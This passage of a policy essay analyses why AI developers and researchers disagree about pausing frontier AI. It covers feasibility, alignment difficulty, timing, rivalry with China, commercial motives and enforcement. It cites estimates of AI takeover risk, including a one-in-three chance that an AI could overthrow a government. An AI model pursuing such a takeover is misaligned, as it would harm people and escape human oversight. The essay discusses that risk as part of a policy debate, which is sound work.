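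But he would join such a pause, so those two objections can't be decisive against every pause. Perhaps he mainly meant that a pause would be "undesirable" if authoritarian states ignored it.

Amodei may also have meant a longer pause than the year or two he wants for safety research. By the earlier count of deaths that superintelligence might prevent, a two-year delay does as much harm as a 1.5-percentage-point increase in extinction risk, and a ten-year delay does as much as a 7.5-point increase. If either pause would lower the risk from 10% to 5%, only the two-year pause would be worthwhile. Asking him whether he would sign a verified ten-year pause would help distinguish between these readings.

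The 10% in that example is lower than Amodei's own 25%, but he doesn't treat the risk as fixed. In the November essay, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" and argued that careful developers and governments can make the risks very small. A campaigner might agree with him on the 25% but think that only stopping would lower the risk.

That difference matters a great deal in the model. If regulation and a slower pace could cut the risk of building AI from 25% to 10%, the chance of success needed to justify campaigning in the first example would rise from 33% to 83%. Someone who expects careful development to work can therefore reject a pause even if they think it will probably succeed.

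### What builders have done to make a pause possible

Besides answering a hypothetical question, Anthropic has let in evaluators and published figures on its training that inspectors would need. According to 杨's *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (2026), a Chinese news report, Amodei also supports an effort by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to create a global system for regulating AI safety. Burnham hopes to use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to reach an agreement.

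Some of Anthropic's other measures would make a slowdown safer without making a treaty more likely. 杨 reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people, a little under 2% of its July staff, from core research and development to safety, alignment and monitoring. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Better security helps because a company can't safely slow down if a rival can steal its best model.

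OpenAI's record is more mixed. It endorsed the staff letter, and its president, Greg Brockman, has backed limits on capability. But Brockman also helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support pro-industry candidates. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the fund opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A candidate elected on that platform would be unlikely to support a treaty with China.

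A company whose strategy depends on a pause being infeasible could publish a detailed case for that belief, even though it can't be expected to negotiate a treaty by itself. Critics of Anthropic complain that it hasn't published one.

### The argument over Hubinger's proposal

That complaint came up in an online discussion of Hubinger's proposal to require a minimum share of compute for safety research. Hubinger argued that the rule would be easy to enforce, because companies know how they use their compute and many employees could report a violation. A critic asked why he didn't advocate a global stop instead, and whether anyone had written a serious argument that a stop was infeasible. The critic had looked for such an argument and asked Anthropic employees for one, without success.

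Nobody in the discussion produced such a document, but several people explained why they were doubtful. One thought public hostility to AI was widespread but shallow, and expected voters to punish politicians who damaged the economy or risked a war to stop it. Another argued that treaties are always difficult, so people who want one should have to show how it would work. The critic replied that a company building potentially catastrophic technology because of an assumption should also have to defend that assumption to the public. Both are right, since a proposal and a reason for taking a large risk each need evidence.

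A supporter of Hubinger's rule offered a simple way to compare it with a pause. Suppose dangerous AI is x years away at the present pace, and reliable alignment is y years away. A policy multiplies the speed of capability research by c and the speed of safety research by s. Alignment arrives in time if

y/s < x/c.

The table applies this to a case where dangerous AI is three years away and alignment is six. The speeds are invented.

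| Policy | c | s | Years to dangerous AI | Years to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Minimum share of compute for safety | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Leaky pause that also disrupts safety work | 0.25 | 0.25 | 12 | 24 |
| Leaky pause with safety work unaffected | 0.25 | 1 | 12 | 6 |

The two leaky pauses are equally feasible and slow capabilities by the same amount, but only one leaves enough time. Hubinger's supporter feared the other, because the people who evaded a ban would care less about safety. The critic expected useful work to continue, since researchers still lack basic concepts for understanding what an AI values and could develop them without stronger models. This part of their disagreement was about how alignment research makes progress, so China signing on would not have settled it.

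Feasibility better explains the views of other participants. One would have imposed a global pause if given the power, but feared that a weak ban would leave the American and Chinese governments running secret programmes. Hubinger is another example. In 2023 he put the probability of doom at around 80%, yet he considered global stops basically unworkable and preferred rules requiring developers to meet safety standards as their models improved. With an estimate that high, he could hardly have rejected a stop because he thought the danger too small.

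One person in the discussion thought that political will for a pause depended on how hard alignment seemed. If most developers put the risk at 10% or lower, many people would take that chance for a longer and better life, and governments would not make a treaty a priority. Clearer evidence that alignment is hard might then do more to make a pause feasible than another draft treaty would. The disagreement about feasibility is therefore difficult to separate from the one about alignment.

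### The debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast

Timing can matter more than either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel (2026) expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot. Both thought that if superintelligence will require some kind of global treaty, America should stop antagonising China.

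Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about how soon AI could become better than any human expert through an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo thought this more likely than not before 2029, while Erdil gave it about a 20% chance. Erdil doubted that AI could speed up its own development by a factor of 20 or so without much more compute or data. His median date for full automation was 2040, and he thought it was too early to pause.

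This would be a good reason to wait even if everyone were ready to sign. Suppose governments will tolerate only one pause, lasting two years. If Kokotajlo is right, they should start it almost immediately. If AI becomes dangerous around Erdil's date for full automation, a pause that started now would end more than a decade too early. Patel subtitled the episode with a line from the discussion, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On that view, waiting could also make a later pause easier to agree on, if the warning came before the disaster.

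The discussion is only a partial test, because the two men also disagree about the risk. They differed over how well much more powerful AIs would treat people, and how reassuring it is that today's AIs are mostly nice. But the discussion shows that someone can oppose a pause now without thinking China would refuse it.

### How hard alignment is, and what time would buy

Amodei's reasons for changing his mind this year are some of the best evidence that feasibility is not the main disagreement. He came to support a slowdown because of the Hugging Face incident and the growing role of AI in AI research. Both made the danger look greater and closer, and he then looked harder for ways to slow down, though neither had made China more willing to cooperate or a treaty easier to check. He still cites feasibility against a full halt, so this is stronger evidence about the disagreement over a slowdown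 than about the one over a pause.

If alignment is the real disagreement, builders should respond more to evidence about models than to diplomatic news. Safety methods that kept working as models became stronger would count against a pause. More builders should come to favour a pause if each generation of models misbehaved in new ways that the old methods missed.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is less confident than Amodei. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Developers hope that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an AI would be able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slowed development.

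Christiano sees competition with China as a reason to pause. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

His proposal also answers Dwarkesh Patel's question to Sanders, "Pause to do what?" According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel argued that a halt could increase the risk of an AI takeover. A pause to secure model weights has a definite task, and evaluators can check whether a company has finished it. It is much less clear when a pause to solve alignment would end. Karnofsky wrote in his post *We're not ready* (2023) that even decades might not be long enough to prepare, because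 the necessary breakthroughs in alignment have no timetable. A pause meant to last that long would also be much more likely to end early.

### A Chinese lead or an AI takeover?

People can also agree on every probability but disagree about how bad the outcomes are. Suppose a failed pause raises the risk of an AI takeover from 25% to 35%, as before, and adds 40 percentage points to the chance that China dominates the world through AI. Someone who considers Chinese dominance a tenth as bad as a takeover would count those 40 points as four points of takeover risk, and would need a 41% chance of success to justify campaigning, up from 33%. Someone who considers it half as bad would count them as 20 points and need a 60% chance.

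Evidence about how Beijing would use advanced AI could narrow this difference, but some of it is a difference in values. One test is to ask builders whether they would support a verified pause that began with China slightly ahead. Those who mainly fear losing control of AI should say yes, but those who mainly fear authoritarian power might refuse. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first suggests he would find such a pause hard to accept, though he could also be worried about their safety standards.

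### The value of going faster, and the price of enforcement

Some people think the benefits of superintelligence would justify the risk even if a pause were easy to arrange. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing it would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wolajacy warns that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence.

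Part of this argument is about facts. Rapid growth in investment has driven much of AI's recent progress, and wolajacy expects a pause to scare investors away. Progress would then depend on the slower improvement of chips. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks people greatly exaggerate the danger that development would never restart. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) compares them to somebody on fire who objects to having the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. Investment in AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and took years to recover each time. That history supports Grace's view that development would restart, though it also supports wolajacy's concern that restarting could be slow.

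People also disagree about enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, a year after he had proposed deterring dangerous AI projects with sabotage. Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur, replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Hodak's objection could mean that governments would be unable to watch everyone, or that they shouldn't. Inspecting only the largest data centres would partly address both concerns if the pause were short. Belrose would still oppose a global pause even if it were achievable, whatever the evidence showed about Chinese intentions.

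*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats the feasibility and desirability of restraint in practice as the hard questions. The two are hard to separate because a pause's appeal can depend on how governments enforce it. Hodak might support a treaty enforced by a few thousand inspectors, but many people who now support a pause would not support one that required software on every home computer.

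### Could commercial interest explain it?

AI developers make money from AI, and people find it easy to believe a forecast that lets them keep their jobs. An engineer who honestly expects a pause to fail may still have examined the case for a pause less carefully than the case against it.

This explanation is hard to test from what companies say, because a leading developer that cared only about profit would say much the same as one that cared only about safety but feared being overtaken. Either would oppose stopping alone and might welcome a slowdown that bound its competitors.

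Decisions that put a company at a commercial disadvantage are better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. It probably lost some advantage by delaying a new model for at least six weeks and by publishing its training figures. But such decisions can also attract recruits and customers, as his Race to the Top theory predicts. A harder test would be whether Anthropic, after falling behind, still supported common limits that would keep it behind.

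Clear proof of a commercial motive would be a reason to give company leaders' forecasts less weight and to ask people with less at stake, including treaty negotiators and experts on China, but it would not show that a pause is feasible.

### Selling the race to Washington

AI companies have also helped create the political conditions they cite against a pause. Transformer traces how they used competition with China to seek contracts, subsidies and lighter regulation. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling the president that America had to win the "AI War".

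Opponents of regulation made the same argument. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to it, including one for looser copyright rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an open secret in Washington that adding the word "China" gets things done.

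The argument that America must win the race with China can support opposite policies. Anthropic wants to restrict chip sales so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia has said that America wins by selling its technology to the world. They can't both be right about how to win, but both tell officials that the race should decide the policy.

China's plans look less like a race to superintelligence. Its main strategy for using AI across the economy mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human abilities), and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore paths to AGI. The government also hasn't brought China's computing power together, which a serious national project would probably require. Several Chinese companies want to build such systems, but their budgets are much smaller than those of their American rivals.

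Transformer warns that the belief that China is racing could become self-fulfilling. American officials who hold it have restricted China's access to chips and announced that they mean to dominate AI. Chinese officials can then reasonably conclude that AI is too important to leave to the Americans. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the first line of Trump's plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

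The article's author co-wrote the research behind it and so has an interest in its conclusion. But the article also criticises people close to Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy, for promoting the race, which makes it more credible. It shows that companies encouraged Washington to see AI as a race, but not that Washington would otherwise have cooperated with Beijing. The two governments were already rivals over trade, Taiwan and military power.

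### Does calling a pause infeasible make it so?

In 2023 Connor Leahy and a co-author named only as Gabe made a similar charge against people who work on AI safety. They said they had met many who privately wanted AI development to stop but considered that infeasible. These people therefore promoted milder policies and kept quiet about wanting a stop, for fear of sounding extreme. Politicians then heard that few experts wanted one. Leahy and Gabe called this behavior lying for personal gain.

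Silence could mislead a politician about how many experts want a halt. Suppose 60 of 100 experts want one, but only ten of them say so, while the 40 who don't want one speak freely. Then 20% of the opinions the politician hears will favour a halt, and each of the 50 silent experts can cite that figure as proof that speaking up would be pointless.

Several readers thought the accusation went too far. One pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another doubted that most safety researchers wanted a stop, and worried that Leahy and Gabe would treat sincere disagreement as dishonesty. A safety researcher who answered a similar demand elsewhere agreed that a good enough pause would work, but compared making everyone say so to making climate scientists declare that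 ending capitalism would solve climate change.

Leahy and Gabe have a stronger case about omissions. One reader recalled Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. When a senator quoted his warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence and asked about jobs, Altman talked about jobs. When pressed about his worst fear, he spoke of "significant harm to the world" and did not mention extinction. Senators who wanted to know whether a pause was worth considering needed to hear about that risk.

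Exaggerating the chances of a pause is not a remedy. In the model's first example, someone who campaigned for a pause because a forecast put its chances at 50% would make catastrophe more likely if the true chance was 10%. One reader of Plan A doubted that the world could pause and hoped to be wrong, but thought that if it couldn't, people were better off knowing.

Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by giving two numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that American and Chinese leaders seriously try for a pause, and a 50% chance that they succeed if they do. The overall chance is 5%, but reporting only that figure may discourage the leaders from trying. The 50% figure is just as honest and more useful to a leader deciding whether to try.

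Beliefs matter most when both sides would prefer to stop. In the stag hunt described earlier, each country pauses only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pause. If both put that chance at 60%, they race, and if both put it at 70%, they pause, even though their preferences are the same in both cases. A more hopeful forecast would not change the choice of a country in deadlock. Where countries would gain by cheating, they would need inspections as well as a more hopeful forecast.

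A company could stop first to find out what its rivals would do. Replying to Scott Alexander's argument against unilateral pauses, Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one frontier developer stop capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. Irving adds that a promise to pause if others do isn't necessarily easier to obtain than a pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions.

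A company that ran such a trial would lose some of its lead, and with American rivals only months apart, the trial would have to be short. If the others kept going, sceptics would have better evidence about rival companies than they have now. The trial would reveal little about Beijing, which might not respond to a pause by a single American firm.

### How quickly opinions can move

The same-day endorsements of Amodei's September essay by Musk, Altman and Hassabis suggest that apparent agreement among company leaders can form within hours.

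Their private opinions need not have changed that fast. Imagine four leaders who all want a slowdown. The first will say so regardless of what the others do, the second once one other leader has spoken, the third once two have, and the fourth once three have. When the first speaks, the other three soon follow. If the second instead waits for two others, only the first speaks, even though all four still want a slowdown.

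All three men had already shown some support for pausing or pacing, which fits this account. Amodei's essay mainly gave them an occasion to agree in public. This is evidence for Leahy and Gabe's claim that silence can hide support, and a reason to distrust confident statements that the industry would never accept a limit.

But endorsing the essay committed them to very little, and it had ruled out a halt. Governments have moved less, and by November Trump had gone no further than "minimum guardrails".

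Opinion in China may be less fixed than Beijing's official statements suggest. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) found that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it. Sceptics can change their minds about a slowdown, as Amodei did.
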